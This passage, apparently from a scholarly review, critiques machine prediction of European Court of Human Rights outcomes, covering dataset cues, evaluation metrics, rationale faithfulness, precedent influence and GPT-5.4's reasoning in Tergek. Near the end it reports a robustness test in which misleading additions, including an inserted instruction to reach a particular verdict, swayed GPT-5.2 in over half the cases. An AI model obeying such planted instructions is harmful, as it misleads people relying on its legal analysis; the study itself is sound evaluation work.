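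A model could score well on this dataset just by recognising inadmissible cases. Suppose it identifies every one by its layout and answers "violation" for everything else. It would be right about all the violations and 636 of the 1,024 recorded non-violations, but wrong about the other 388, in which the Court examined a complaint and found no violation. With violations making up 66% of the test set, its macro-F1 would be about 84, higher than any of the scores of Santosh and colleagues' models. Those models probably made a different mix of errors, but we can't tell from their scores alone whether they mostly learned to recognise inadmissible cases. Hiding a few words, the length and the numbers would not prevent this if the two types of document still differed in other ways.

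The count of 652 may be too strict. Namazov and colleagues exclude all inadmissible cases on the grounds that the Court has not assessed the merits, but the label "no violation" is defensible for complaints that the Court rejected on their substance, as Medvedeva and colleagues assume. A fair number of the published inadmissible cases may be of this kind, because HUDOC leaves out most single-judge decisions, and so most purely formal rejections. Even if the labels were correct, the layout would still reveal them, so the cue would have to be removed separately.

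Later datasets have less of this problem. Namazov and colleagues confirmed 726 of the 762 non-violations recorded in the training set of the dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2021. They also built their own dataset from about 89,000 English documents in HUDOC, which yielded 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. LEGAL-BERT achieved an F1 of 0.77 on a balanced selection of these cases, where guessing would give about 0.5. The outcome therefore remains fairly predictable when inadmissible cases are excluded. Some of that predictability may be due to leakage, because the input is the facts section of the judgment.

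### Other choices that hide a cue

Researchers make many such decisions about data, often without discussing them. In *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested several of these decisions on 14,910 Strasbourg cases, using four kinds of model, including an SVM and BERT. When removing unnecessary detail from the text, they replaced every paragraph number with the same symbol, which also hides where the numbering starts.

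They were particularly concerned about how researchers measure success. On their data, always answering "violation" gives an accuracy of 81.55% and an F1 for violations of 89.83%. They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

TP and TN are the numbers of violations and non-violations the model identifies correctly. FP is the number of non-violations it labels as violations, and FN is the number of violations it misses. The MCC is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, and by convention it is 0 for a model that always makes the same prediction. In one of their experiments, a combination of nine simple models, each trained on a different Article, predicted a violation in 99.5% of cases. Its accuracy was 91.2%, but its MCC was only 0.05.

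Macro-F1 also exposes this kind of model, but neither measure shows whether a model relies on surface cues. A model that recognises inadmissible cases by their layout would score well on both, because it would get many cases of each outcome right.

Performance also depends on which sections of a judgment a model is trained on. Steging and colleagues trained models on the procedure section alone, on the facts alone and on both. When predicting whether there was any violation in balanced data, the models achieved MCCs of 0.39 to 0.45 with the procedure section and 0.46 to 0.51 with the facts. They conclude that the facts are essential. As in the 2016 study, however, the procedure section did surprisingly well for a text that contains little about the events. If a model can achieve most of its best score with this section alone, much of what it uses probably has no bearing on the merits.

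The dates of the training cases had little effect on performance. For Article 6 cases decided between 2000 and 2022, the SVM had an average MCC of 0.35 whether it trained only on earlier cases or on a random selection that included later ones. Training on the previous five years also worked about as well as training on the previous 35. Steging and colleagues suggest that the interpretation of Article 6 was stable enough for old cases to remain useful. The models may instead have relied on drafting habits or types of complaint that changed little, in which case their performance might have stayed the same even if the law had changed.

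Researchers must choose how to label even an ordinary judgment, because the Grand Chamber may later disagree with it. A seven-judge Chamber decides most of the cases in these datasets, and the Grand Chamber takes up only a few. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) therefore compares nine ways of treating Chamber judgments under Article 6, such as accepting them as correct, leaving them out, or using each judge's vote as a separate label. The study trained models on cases from before 2015 and had them predict later ones.

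Training on the Chamber's own labels, as most studies do, gave an average MCC of 0.14 on 871 later Chamber cases and −0.05 on 34 Grand Chamber cases. Training only on Grand Chamber cases, with more weight on those that resembled Chamber cases, gave 0.01 on the Chamber cases and 0.23 on the Grand Chamber cases. The Grand Chamber results came from too few cases and varied too much between training runs to show which method is best. An MCC of 0.14 is low for a model tested on the same kind of judgment it trained on, which suggests that there is much less for a model to learn when the task is limited to one Article and the test to later cases.

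### Whether the respondent state is a legitimate cue

Lawyers would agree that "represented" is irrelevant, but they might disagree about the name of the respondent state. Santosh and colleagues hide it as forbidden information. Medvedeva and colleagues keep it because they write that some countries are "notorious violators of specific rights". They accept that removing such information makes sense in a system that makes decisions, but they wanted to forecast judgments and oppose using their models to decide cases.

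A hypothetical example shows why both positions can be right. Suppose the Court has found a violation in 90% of the prison cases against one state and 40% of those against another. Two prisoners, one in each state, submit identical complaints about overcrowding that do not mention the size of their cells. A forecaster should give the prisoner in the first state better odds, because the state's record is evidence about the missing detail. A judge has to find out how large each cell is. If the cells and all the other conditions are the same, the judge would have no justification for deciding the cases differently. The state's name should therefore matter less to the forecast as the text includes more of the facts.

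Researchers could test whether a model relies on the state's identity by changing the name of the state in a complaint, along with the names of its courts and cities, and leaving the events as they are. A change in the prediction would be reasonable for a forecasting tool but an error for a system that is supposed to apply the Convention, unless the case depended on something specific to the state's law.

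That exception makes it difficult to hide the state without also hiding legally relevant facts. Ichim observed that some patterns of fact, including prison overcrowding, are specific to particular states. If the Court has already held that a country's prisons have a systemic problem, the earlier judgment is a legal reason in the next case, even though the country's name is not. Gradient reversal cannot make this distinction because it discourages any feature that helps to identify the state, which could include a description of the practice the applicant complains about. This might explain why hiding the state lowered macro-F1 by two points on the task of predicting violated Articles, although a difference that small could also be due to chance.

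A system's purpose can also change after it is built. A lawyer who uses a forecast to advise a client has good reason to want it to include the state's record. But Medvedeva and McBride warn that such tools could encourage lawyers to base their strategy on factors other than the legal merits. If the Court used the same forecast to choose which applications to examine first, a prisoner in a country with a good record would wait longer because other people's complaints had failed. The model would still only be forecasting, but its output would affect how the Court treats each applicant, so Santosh and colleagues' stricter standard should apply.

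### Cues that nobody has identified

Removing a known cue can show that a model relied on it, as it did when the score fell from 81 to 51. If the score hardly changes, the model may be using legally relevant facts, or it may have switched to another cue. The fully repaired model's score of 81.5 fits either explanation, but its modest agreement with the experts makes it less likely that the model was using legally relevant facts. Santosh and colleagues suspect that some of the model's attention moved to irrelevant features that their method could not reveal.

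They saw this kind of substitution when they trained models to predict which Articles an applicant had invoked. Deleting the most predictive words barely affected the decision trees, even after several rounds, because other words on the same topic always remained. The method also covers only single words, the length of the text and the state, so it could miss a cue that depends on word order, on a combination of words far apart, or on how much space the Court gives to each side. A single expert sorted the words, and another might have sorted them differently, just as Watson and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed about some phrases from employment claims.

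The Convention sometimes requires a state to take active steps to protect people. In such cases, Ichim noted, the Court may emphasise the national authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts when it does not. This emphasis may come from the drafter, who knew the result, and a model that learned to recognise it would be relying on leakage. The problem would be very hard to handle with any list of words, because the same sentences can also describe what the authorities did, which is legally relevant and can't be hidden without removing part of the case.

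Researchers can test a model without a list of cues by changing one fact at a time, as in the experiments with the invented benefit. In a case of this kind, they could keep the stock phrases, the length and the state the same, and change only whether the police responded to a credible threat. If experts agreed that this should change the result but the prediction stayed the same, the model would have failed to account for a legally relevant fact, even if nobody could say which cue it had used instead.

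## Whether models weigh the passages and precedents that lawyers do

Another way to check a model without a list of cues is to identify which parts of a case drove its prediction and ask lawyers whether those parts matter. Lawyers justify a result by citing facts and earlier judgments, and researchers have tested models on both. Some extract the passages a model relied on and show them to experts. Others trace which past cases influenced a prediction and compare them with the cases the Court cited. Both tests depend on methods for identifying what influenced a prediction, and these methods can also be wrong.

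### Faithful and plausible rationales

A rationale is the part of the input that supposedly supports a prediction. In some models, one part of the network selects passages as the rationale and another part predicts from them. Other methods take a trained model, score how much each word contributed to its prediction, using a technique such as integrated gradients, and keep the highest-scoring words.

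Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful rationales, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people. Researchers often confuse the two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the explanations with content words more and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Conversely, if a model relies on the word "represented", a faithful rationale will highlight that word, and a lawyer will rightly find it unconvincing.

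Experts can therefore judge only whether an explanation is plausible. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This also means that a lawyer's rejection of a rationale counts against the model only if the rationale is faithful.

The usual tests of faithfulness delete text and measure how the prediction changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, define two scores. For a text *x*, a rationale *r* and a predicted outcome *y*,

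comprehensiveness = p(*y* | *x*) − p(*y* | *x* without *r*)

sufficiency = p(*y* | *x*) − p(*y* | *r* alone)

Suppose a model gives a violation a probability of 0.90 from the full facts, 0.70 without the rationale and 0.80 from the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed, 0.20, and sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, 0.10. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because the prediction depends on it and on little else.

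Some researchers rescale these scores using the model's output for a blank text. If that output is 0.50, removing the whole text lowers the model's output by 0.40. Keeping only the rationale lowers it by 0.10, so the normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75. Removing only the rationale lowers it by 0.20, so the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. Higher is better for both normalised scores.

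Deletion tests have the same weaknesses as experiments that remove cues. Another passage may carry the same information as the deleted one, and the model may react to the gap because it never trained on text with gaps. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits the second weakness with a procedure that detects whether the input is a full text or a fragment and changes the output only for fragments. On a dataset of medical articles, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 on full texts stayed at 58.2.

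### Paragraphs that support an allegation

Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) published the first expert rationales for Strasbourg Court cases in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*. They had their model predict which Articles an applicant had invoked rather than who won, because the facts are usually enough to predict the allegations, whereas the outcome depends heavily on case law. The model scored each paragraph of the facts from 0 to 1 and based its prediction on those above 0.5.

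They tested four constraints on which paragraphs the model selected. Sparsity limited the selection to about 30% of the paragraphs. Continuity favoured neighbouring paragraphs, but they dropped it because it did not help. Comprehensiveness required the selected paragraphs to be more informative than the ones left out. A selection can meet that requirement and still miss an important paragraph, so they added singularity, which required the selection to beat a random one as well.

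A legal expert then marked the paragraphs that clearly indicated an allegation in 50 test cases. These cases involved only Articles 2, 3, 5 and 6, which depend more on the facts than Article 10 does. The team also collected the paragraphs that the Court itself referred to in its reasons. The table shows how far each set overlapped with an equal number of the models' top-ranked paragraphs.

| Selection method | Overlap with the expert | Overlap with the Court's references |
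|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.1% | 30.2% |
| Sparsity | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Sparsity and comprehensiveness | 50.9% | 43.0% |
| Sparsity and singularity | 53.6% | 45.1% |
| Training on the Court's references | 51.4% | 43.1% |

The expert would typically mark nine paragraphs in a 25-paragraph case. The best model's nine highest-ranked paragraphs would include about five of those, compared with about three for nine paragraphs chosen at random. The differences between the trained models are too small to mean much, since scores varied by two to seven points between training runs.

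On the same 50 cases, the best model chose only about half of the expert's paragraphs but predicted the allegations almost as well as the expert did, with an F1 of 87.6 against 92.3. Chalkidis and colleagues found that models took references to medical examinations as support for an allegation of ill-treatment even when there was no concrete evidence of ill-treatment. But a rationale that only partly overlaps with the expert's may still be adequate, because the expert said that some of the marked paragraphs would often have been enough to justify an allegation.

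The rationales were also only partly faithful. On the test set, the model with the singularity constraint had an F1 of 72.8 when given the full facts, 70.5 when given only the paragraphs it had chosen, and 55.9 when given only those it had left out. A random classifier scored 30.8, so the omitted paragraphs still contained much of what the model could use.

### Ten cases and two experts

Namazov and colleagues tested rationales for outcomes, which bears more directly on whether a model has learned what makes a complaint succeed. They trained LEGAL-BERT on data from 3,146 cases, half with a violation and half without, with a similar mix of Articles and dates in each half. Its F1 was 0.76 on Article 6 cases and 0.83 on Article 8 cases. They then applied two extraction methods to the trained model.

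Masked Rationale Creation (MaRC) gives each token a value between 0 and 1, where 0 blanks the token out and 1 keeps it. It searches for the values that minimise

−log p(*y* | kept text) + log p(*y* | remaining text) + penalties

The first term favours selecting text that supports the predicted outcome, and the second favours selecting all of it. The penalties discourage long or scattered selections. The other method, Flexible Instance-Specific Rationale Extraction (ISR), tries seven ways of scoring tokens and several passage lengths. For each case, it keeps the combination that selects the passage whose removal changes the prediction most.

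| Measure | Random text | MaRC | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| F1 from the rationale alone (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| F1 without the rationale (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Namazov and colleagues describe these faithfulness scores as strong, which seems generous. MaRC searches for text that scores well on almost exactly the first two measures, so its lead on them is unsurprising. Removing random text lowered the model's F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, and removing the text ISR chose lowered it only two points further. The model apparently performs poorly when any text is missing. The team also removed the same share of tokens for every method and retrained the model. In this test, MaRC and ISR both did moderately well, but the model's plain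 attention weights, which determine how it combines information from different tokens, did best.

The legal experts worked on ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. Expert A read the facts of each case, knowing the Article and the result, and marked the passages that supported the result. MaRC and ISR each produced a set of passages for every case too, making 30 sets in total. Expert B saw only the extracted passages and decided, for each set, whether they together supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one.

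ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed on both in seven. Expert A's passages were far more sufficient, even though they contained less text than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183). Expert A had chosen whole paragraphs or long parts of them, which kept the order of events clear. The extraction methods often produced fragments. From *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, ISR extracted 25 snippets such as "sold the" and "the neighbours", which Expert B called "random words". In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, where a father wanted his children returned to Spain, one of MaRC's passages reported that Hungary's Constitutional Court had cancelled the earlier decisions "on the grounds that", but ended before giving those grounds.

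Namazov and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace Expert B. They gave the same 30 sets to Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, open models from 2023 and 2024 that are much weaker than current ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of items on which two judges agree and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Without examples to follow, Llama had the highest κ, at 0.40 for sufficiency and 0.29 for support. Gemma was slightly below chance on both. Even Llama's 0.40 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71.

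Giving the models examples of Expert B's assessments did not solve the problem. When the team supplied the examples in polished wording, Mixtral and Gemma agreed closely with each other on sufficiency (0.87) but only weakly with Expert B (about 0.2 each). Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either agrees with a lawyer.

### How much the expert test can support

Ten cases are too few to establish how often these methods fail. Nine failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, and seven in ten with a rate from 35% to 93%. The test cannot show that MaRC is better than ISR, or even that most of MaRC's rationales are bad. All ten cases ended in a violation, so the test also provides no evidence about the passages behind a prediction of no violation.

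Only Expert B judged the machine rationales, but their low opinion was probably not a personal quirk, because several experts reached a similar view in an earlier trial. They labelled 329 passages from five other cases, and a majority found that only 21 gave any support to a violation. The experts agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two judges) of 0.73 for MaRC's passages and 0.53 for ISR's.

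The form of the passages is a bigger problem. Expert A's were ordinary sentences, while the machine's were in lower case with broken punctuation, so Expert B could easily have guessed which was which. Much of the criticism was also about readability. The fragment from *Vassallo* is useless as an explanation, but it points to a decision that delayed the children's return, and the case was about delay. Extending each fragment to the full sentence and having Expert B judge them again would show how many of the failures came from how the passages were cut.

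The test is good evidence that a lawyer could not use these rationales to justify a decision. It is much weaker evidence that the model ignored the facts that mattered, because the rationales may not reflect what the model used.

### Lawyers also disagree

A defender of the models could reply that lawyers would not choose the same passages as each other either. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two experts in human rights law to read the facts of 40 Strasbourg cases. For each Article the applicant had invoked, the experts predicted the outcome and highlighted the text that made it more likely, covering 76 combinations of case and Article.

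The experts agreed only weakly on what to highlight, with an average kappa of 0.24. Agreement was between 0.62 and 0.85 on six of the datasets that DeYoung and colleagues collected, which involve simpler tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Some of those figures compare each person with a majority vote that included that person's own vote, which makes agreement look higher, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

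The reply therefore has some merit, and nobody should expect a model to match one lawyer's highlighting exactly. But the six models that Xu and colleagues tested agreed with the experts at most half as much as the experts agreed with each other. Their average kappas were about 0.12 with one expert and 0.09 to 0.10 with the other. Giving the models the text of the Articles improved their predictions, raising micro-F1 (an F1 calculated over all the Articles together) from about 66 to 74, but hardly changed these kappas.

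Much of the experts' disagreement seems to have come from unclear instructions rather than uncertainty about the law. Article 6 covers many separate rights, and the experts weren't told which of them the applicant had invoked. Their average kappa was 0.15 for that Article and 0.26 for the others. It was 0.09 for secondary complaints missing from the Court's database and 0.28 for the rest. The experts agreed more on cases that had divided the judges (0.34) than on unanimous ones (0.22), although a divided court might suggest a difficult legal question. Xu and colleagues suggest that later case law may have settled these questions by the time the experts read the cases.

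They also report that the experts agreed more on what to highlight when their predictions differed. This finding is doubtful because the paper's description of how the predictions were coded implies the opposite result. If it is correct, one explanation would be that both experts noticed the same facts but weighed them differently.

The reply is weaker against the test by Namazov and colleagues, because Expert B did not have to agree with Expert A's choices. Two lawyers can highlight different paragraphs and each accept that the other's paragraphs support a violation. The earlier trial suggests that lawyers agree more closely when they judge passages someone else extracted than when they choose their own.

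### Which past cases drive a prediction

Highlighted facts cannot show how a model uses earlier cases. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) argues that this omission is serious because judges justify decisions by relating the facts to precedent. The Strasbourg Court is not formally bound by its past judgments, but it normally follows them.

The only past cases these models can draw on are those in their training data. To measure how much one of them matters, researchers could remove it, retrain the model and see how its error on a new case changes. With 8,344 training cases, Valvoda and Cotterell would have had to retrain each model thousands of times, so they used influence functions to estimate the effect:

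influence(*z*, *z*′) = −∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here *z* is the past case, *z*′ is the new one, and ℓ is the model's error on a case. The gradient ∇ℓ shows how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect that error. The matrix H describes how quickly the gradient of the overall training error changes as the weights change. The formula first estimates how the weights would shift if the past case counted slightly more in training, then how that shift would affect the error on the new case.

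They classified past cases by comparing outcomes. A precedent is "applied" if its outcome matches that of the new case and "distinguished" if it differs. It is "positive" if the Court had found a violation and "negative" if it had not. Suppose the Court finds a violation of Article 3 in a new case but no violation of Article 8:

| Outcome of the past case | Type of precedent |
|---|---|
| Violation of Article 3 | Applied, positive |
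| No violation of Article 8 | Applied, negative |
| Violation of Article 8 | Distinguished, positive |
| No violation of Article 3 | Distinguished, negative |
| Violation of Article 10 only | None |

They used two lists of precedents, a narrow one with only the cases that the Court cited and a broad one with all past cases in which applicants had invoked the same Articles. They then calculated Spearman's ρ, a correlation based on rank order, between each type of precedent and the influence scores. The table shows the results for the model with the highest overall correlation, a version of LEGAL-BERT.

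| Type of precedent | Cited pairs | ρ, cited | Pairs on the broad list | ρ, broad list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied, positive | 2,012 | 0.013 | 643,377 | 0.180 |
| Applied, negative | 296 | 0.003 | 129,239 | 0.027 |
| Distinguished, positive | 114 | −0.003 | 54,099 | −0.026 |
| Distinguished, negative | 79 | −0.002 | 30,203 | −0.023 |

Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that the models rely mainly on applied precedent, especially earlier violations, while judges use the full range of precedent. They also found that models that predicted better did not necessarily use precedent more like judges. The model with the highest F1 (0.68) had an overall correlation of 0.085 with judges' use of precedent, compared with 0.137 for the model with the lowest F1 (0.64).

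The correlations for cited cases look negligible mostly because citations are so rare. The 8,344 training cases and 913 test cases form about 7.6 million pairs. If a fraction *q* of the pairs are precedents, the correlation cannot exceed √(3*q*(1 − *q*)), even if the model ranks every precedent above every other case. That maximum is only 0.028 for the 2,012 cited pairs in the first row, compared with 0.48 for the broad list, so the observed correlations are about 46% and 37% of their maximums. On these figures, the average cited pair in the first row had a higher influence score than about 73% of all pairs, and the average pair on the broad list had a higher score than about 67%.

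The models give more weight than usual to the cases that the Court cites and follows, but they may not use these cases as the Court does. The Court tends to cite cases about the same kind of complaint as the one it is deciding, and a model that grouped cases by vocabulary would also rank those cases highly.

The contrast with judges also needs qualifying, because about 92% of the cited pairs in the table are applied precedents, so judges too mostly cite cases with the same outcome. The labels are based only on outcomes, so a judge may have cited a precedent labelled as distinguished just to state a general principle. The negative correlations for distinguished precedents are also hard to interpret. A similar case with the opposite outcome normally pushes a prediction in the wrong direction, which gives it the opposite sign from a helpful case. The model may therefore have treated the precedent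 as highly relevant but failed to detect how it differed.

These models would still need to be able to distinguish cases, even if judges rarely do it, because similar cases with opposite outcomes caused most of the 2016 models' mistakes.

### Giving a model the precedents

If models make poor use of the cases they trained on, supplying relevant cases directly might help. Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues trained a search component to find past Strasbourg cases similar to a new one (*Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction*, 2024). They defined the similarity of two cases as the number of Articles both applicants had invoked, divided by the number at least one had invoked.

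In the simpler version, the system mixes the model's own prediction with the outcomes of the similar cases:

p = λ p(model) + (1 − λ) p(similar cases)

The second term gives more weight to closer cases, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The more complex version feeds the past outcomes into the network during training, so the network learns how much weight to give each case.

Both versions raised the score on a measure that, for each Article, compares only violations with cases where the applicant invoked the Article and lost. The score rose from 62.0 to 65.1 with the simpler version and to 67.8 with the best complex one. Recognising which Article a case is about does not raise this score, so the improvement is more than better sorting by topic. The gains were larger for Articles with few training cases, where a handful of similar cases adds more information.

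But the system uses only the facts and outcomes of past cases, not the Court's reasons. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that cases involving the same Articles may be only weakly related. In *Tergek*, such a system might find an earlier case in which a prison had unlawfully withheld books, and move its prediction towards a violation. To distinguish printouts from books, as the Court did, a model would need the reason why withholding the books was a violation and a way to check whether that reason also applied to printouts.

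## Whether current language models reason as the Court does

A large language model could in principle distinguish printouts from books as the Court did in *Tergek*, because it can state a reason and check whether the reason applies to new facts. It needs no training on labelled outcomes, so it has less opportunity to learn the drafting habits found in one dataset. It gives an explanation with its answer, which a lawyer can assess directly. However, the judgment may have been in the model's general training data, and the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

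### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 30 Article 10 judgments the Court published from April 2025 onwards. For each case, the model received the facts and the relevant national law, about 5,000 words on average. It also received the application numbers of the earlier judgments the Court had cited, but not their text.

The team compared three sets of instructions. The basic version instructed the model to apply the Court's standards but didn't describe them. A legal expert prepared the expert version, which listed the four steps of the Article 10 test and what to ask at each one. In the guide version, the model read the Court's official guide to Article 10, wrote its own step-by-step method and then followed it.

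Three senior law students rated the answers to 22 of the cases. They read the Court's reasoning next to two of the model's answers and noted which of the four steps each answer contained. They also rated how comprehensively each answer carried out each step compared with the Court, on a scale from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing. Three newer language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated the answers the same way.

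| Instructions | Steps present (students) | Comprehensiveness (students) | Comprehensiveness (models) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Expert | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Always answering "violation" | – | – | – | 17 of 22 (77%) |

Even with only the basic instructions, the model's answers contained 96% of the steps in the test, most often omitting lawfulness. With the expert instructions, the answers included the missing steps, and their average comprehensiveness score rose from 3.95 to 4.45. About a third of that gain may come from including those steps at all, because each missing step scored 0. Without the zeros, the basic answers would average about 3.95 / 0.96 = 4.1.

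Better instructions did not make the predictions more accurate. With the expert and guide versions, the model was exactly as accurate as always answering "violation", and with the basic version it got one more case right.

The expert instructions printed in the paper also contain a mistake. Their last step is to predict a violation if the interference was necessary and no violation if it was not, which is backwards. If GPT-5.4 received this text, it seems not to have followed the reversed rule. In *Tergek*, for instance, it found the interference unnecessary and predicted a violation.

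Raina and colleagues conclude that the model's analyses are complete in structure but shallow in substance. Average scores of around 4 out of 5 do not obviously support the claim that they are shallow. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from the students' criticisms of the necessity step and from individual cases.

### What the model missed in *Tergek*

GPT-5.4 predicted a violation in *Tergek* with all three sets of instructions, and the Court found none.

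On lawfulness, the answer written with the expert instructions described the measure as having some formal basis in Turkish law. It also included the criticism that the authorities' reasoning was generic and inconsistent, which "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". The answer then moved to the next step without deciding the point, although a firm finding that the measure was unlawful would have settled the case. The difference from the Court's view is understandable here, because the model's input did not include the submissions showing that neither side disputed the legal basis.

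On necessity, however, the model did receive the relevant material. Its input summarized an earlier judgment in which Turkey's Constitutional Court held that inspecting photocopies as if they were books would place an unreasonable burden on prisons. The Strasbourg Court built its own reasoning on that judgment. None of the model's three answers mentions the burden or cites the paragraph that describes it. Their objection is instead that nobody examined the content of the pages, and two of them suggest checking the documents individually as a milder measure, which the Court thought would overwhelm the staff.

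The answers also rely on a Turkish judge's ruling that withholding documents without examining them was unlawful. That ruling was about an earlier letter from the prisoner's sister, whereas the Court was considering the printouts from his wife.

The model also used precedent poorly. All three answers cite *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom*, a case about a ban on political advertising, to support the need for an individual assessment. The Court cited the same judgment for nearly the opposite point, that a general rule can be more practical than examining each case. The model gave the correct application number but apparently got the content of the judgment wrong.

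The model's argument was still respectable. The prisoner's lawyer could have argued that a blanket ban on printouts is disproportionate, and another court might have agreed. But the model failed to address the strongest opposing reason, even though it was in the material the model was given.

An automated check of the citations would hardly have detected this. The Court's reasons refer to four paragraphs of the text that the model received, and each of the three answers cites all but the one about the burden on prisons. Across all the cases, the model cited 81% to 86% of the available paragraphs that the Court relied on, and it never invented a paragraph number. The share was high partly because the model cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13.

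### How much 22 cases can show

Raina and colleagues also found that the comprehensiveness ratings were only weakly correlated (0.08) with whether the prediction was correct. Answers with a correct prediction averaged 4.27, and those with a wrong one averaged 4.20. They conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of reasoning.

That may be true, but the evidence for it is weak. Switching from one set of instructions to another changed whether the prediction was correct in at most one case. The expert and guide versions produced the same number of errors, so they must have failed on the same five cases, and the basic version on four of those five. The comparison therefore depends on how the students rated the answers to five cases. Even if all 60 rated answers were independent, a correlation of 0.08 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.3.

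The ratings also vary too little to show much of a correlation, because most of them are 4 or 5. And a comprehensive answer can still be unsound if it discusses every relevant consideration but gives the wrong one the most weight, which a lawyer would regard as a serious fault.

The accuracy figures are even less informative. Only five of the 22 cases ended without a violation, so a model that got every case right would beat one that always predicted a violation on only those five. The usual two-sided test gives p = 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.06 for that result, so even a perfect model could not have shown a statistically significant advantage. *Tergek* is one of the five cases that GPT-5.4 got wrong, and the study lists a bias towards predicting violations among the model's recurring faults. GPT-5.4 may therefore have missed most or all of the cases without a violation, which would be more worrying than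 its 77% accuracy suggests.

Several features of the study probably made the task easier than a real forecast. GPT-5.4's training data extend to 31 August 2025, so they could include about half of the judgments, though Raina and colleagues expect little memorisation of such recent and less discussed cases. The Court decided *Tergek* four months before the cut-off, but the model got it wrong three times, so it had probably not memorised that judgment. The facts came from the finished judgments, and the list of precedents came from the Court's own reasons, so both could contain hints about the result. These features could have raised the ratings as well as the accuracy.

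Ruling out memorisation altogether would require a new set of cases for each new model. The results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later, so these scores describe one model at one time and don't show the limit of what language models can do.

### Language models as judges of legal reasoning

Rating legal arguments by hand is slow, so it would be useful if language models could do it. The three model judges ranked the instructions in the same order as the students did, with the expert version first and the basic version last. On comprehensiveness, they also agreed with each other much more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09). But each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent with each other but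 are not a valid substitute for human raters.

The low correlations are partly a result of the students' own ratings. The students were usually within one point of each other, but because nearly all their ratings were high, the remaining differences were mostly noise. If an alpha of 0.09 is treated as the correlation between two students, the reliability of the average of three is

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

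Even the ratings of a judge who knew the true quality of every answer would then correlate with that average at only about √0.23 = 0.48. By the same reasoning, one student's ratings would correlate with the average of the other two at about 0.12, lower than any model's correlation. These rough figures suggest that the study cannot show whether the models are worse judges than law students.

The students found the most serious problems in the necessity step, but the models gave their lowest ratings to the step on legitimate aims under two of the three sets of instructions. This is a reason for caution about the models' ratings, because the Court does its balancing in the necessity step, and a model that rates that step too generously would miss the most important problems.

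A model can also give the same verdict as an expert for a different reason. In the study by Namazov and colleagues, the legal expert rejected one set of extracted passages as meaningless. With one prompt, Llama rejected the same passages because they were fragmented, which is close to the expert's objection. With another prompt, it rejected them because they seemed to be about property disputes. Counting only matching verdicts would score both answers the same.

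### Changing the facts

Another way to test a model's reasoning is to change a case and see whether the answer changes when it should. This avoids having to rate arguments. The same approach showed that the networks trained on the invented benefit had not learned all of its conditions.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, tested how language models respond to changes in a case, using a set of 8,000 short cases in Chinese criminal law. Some changes should affect which provisions apply, such as making an intentional act negligent or adding self-defence. Others should not, such as adding an irrelevant expert opinion, a reference to a similar but inapplicable statute, or an instruction to reach a particular verdict. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its own, with a prompt asking it to reason, and with worked examples. They also built a system called LexGuard, in which GPT-5.2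 extracts the facts and proposes provisions, and a separate logic program checks whether the facts meet each provision's conditions.

| System | Answer changed when it should | Answer stayed the same when it should | Misleading addition succeeded | Exact choice among similar offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 6% | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning prompt | 75% | 4% | 54% | 56% |
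| GPT-5.2 with examples | 74% | 7% | 54% | 63% |
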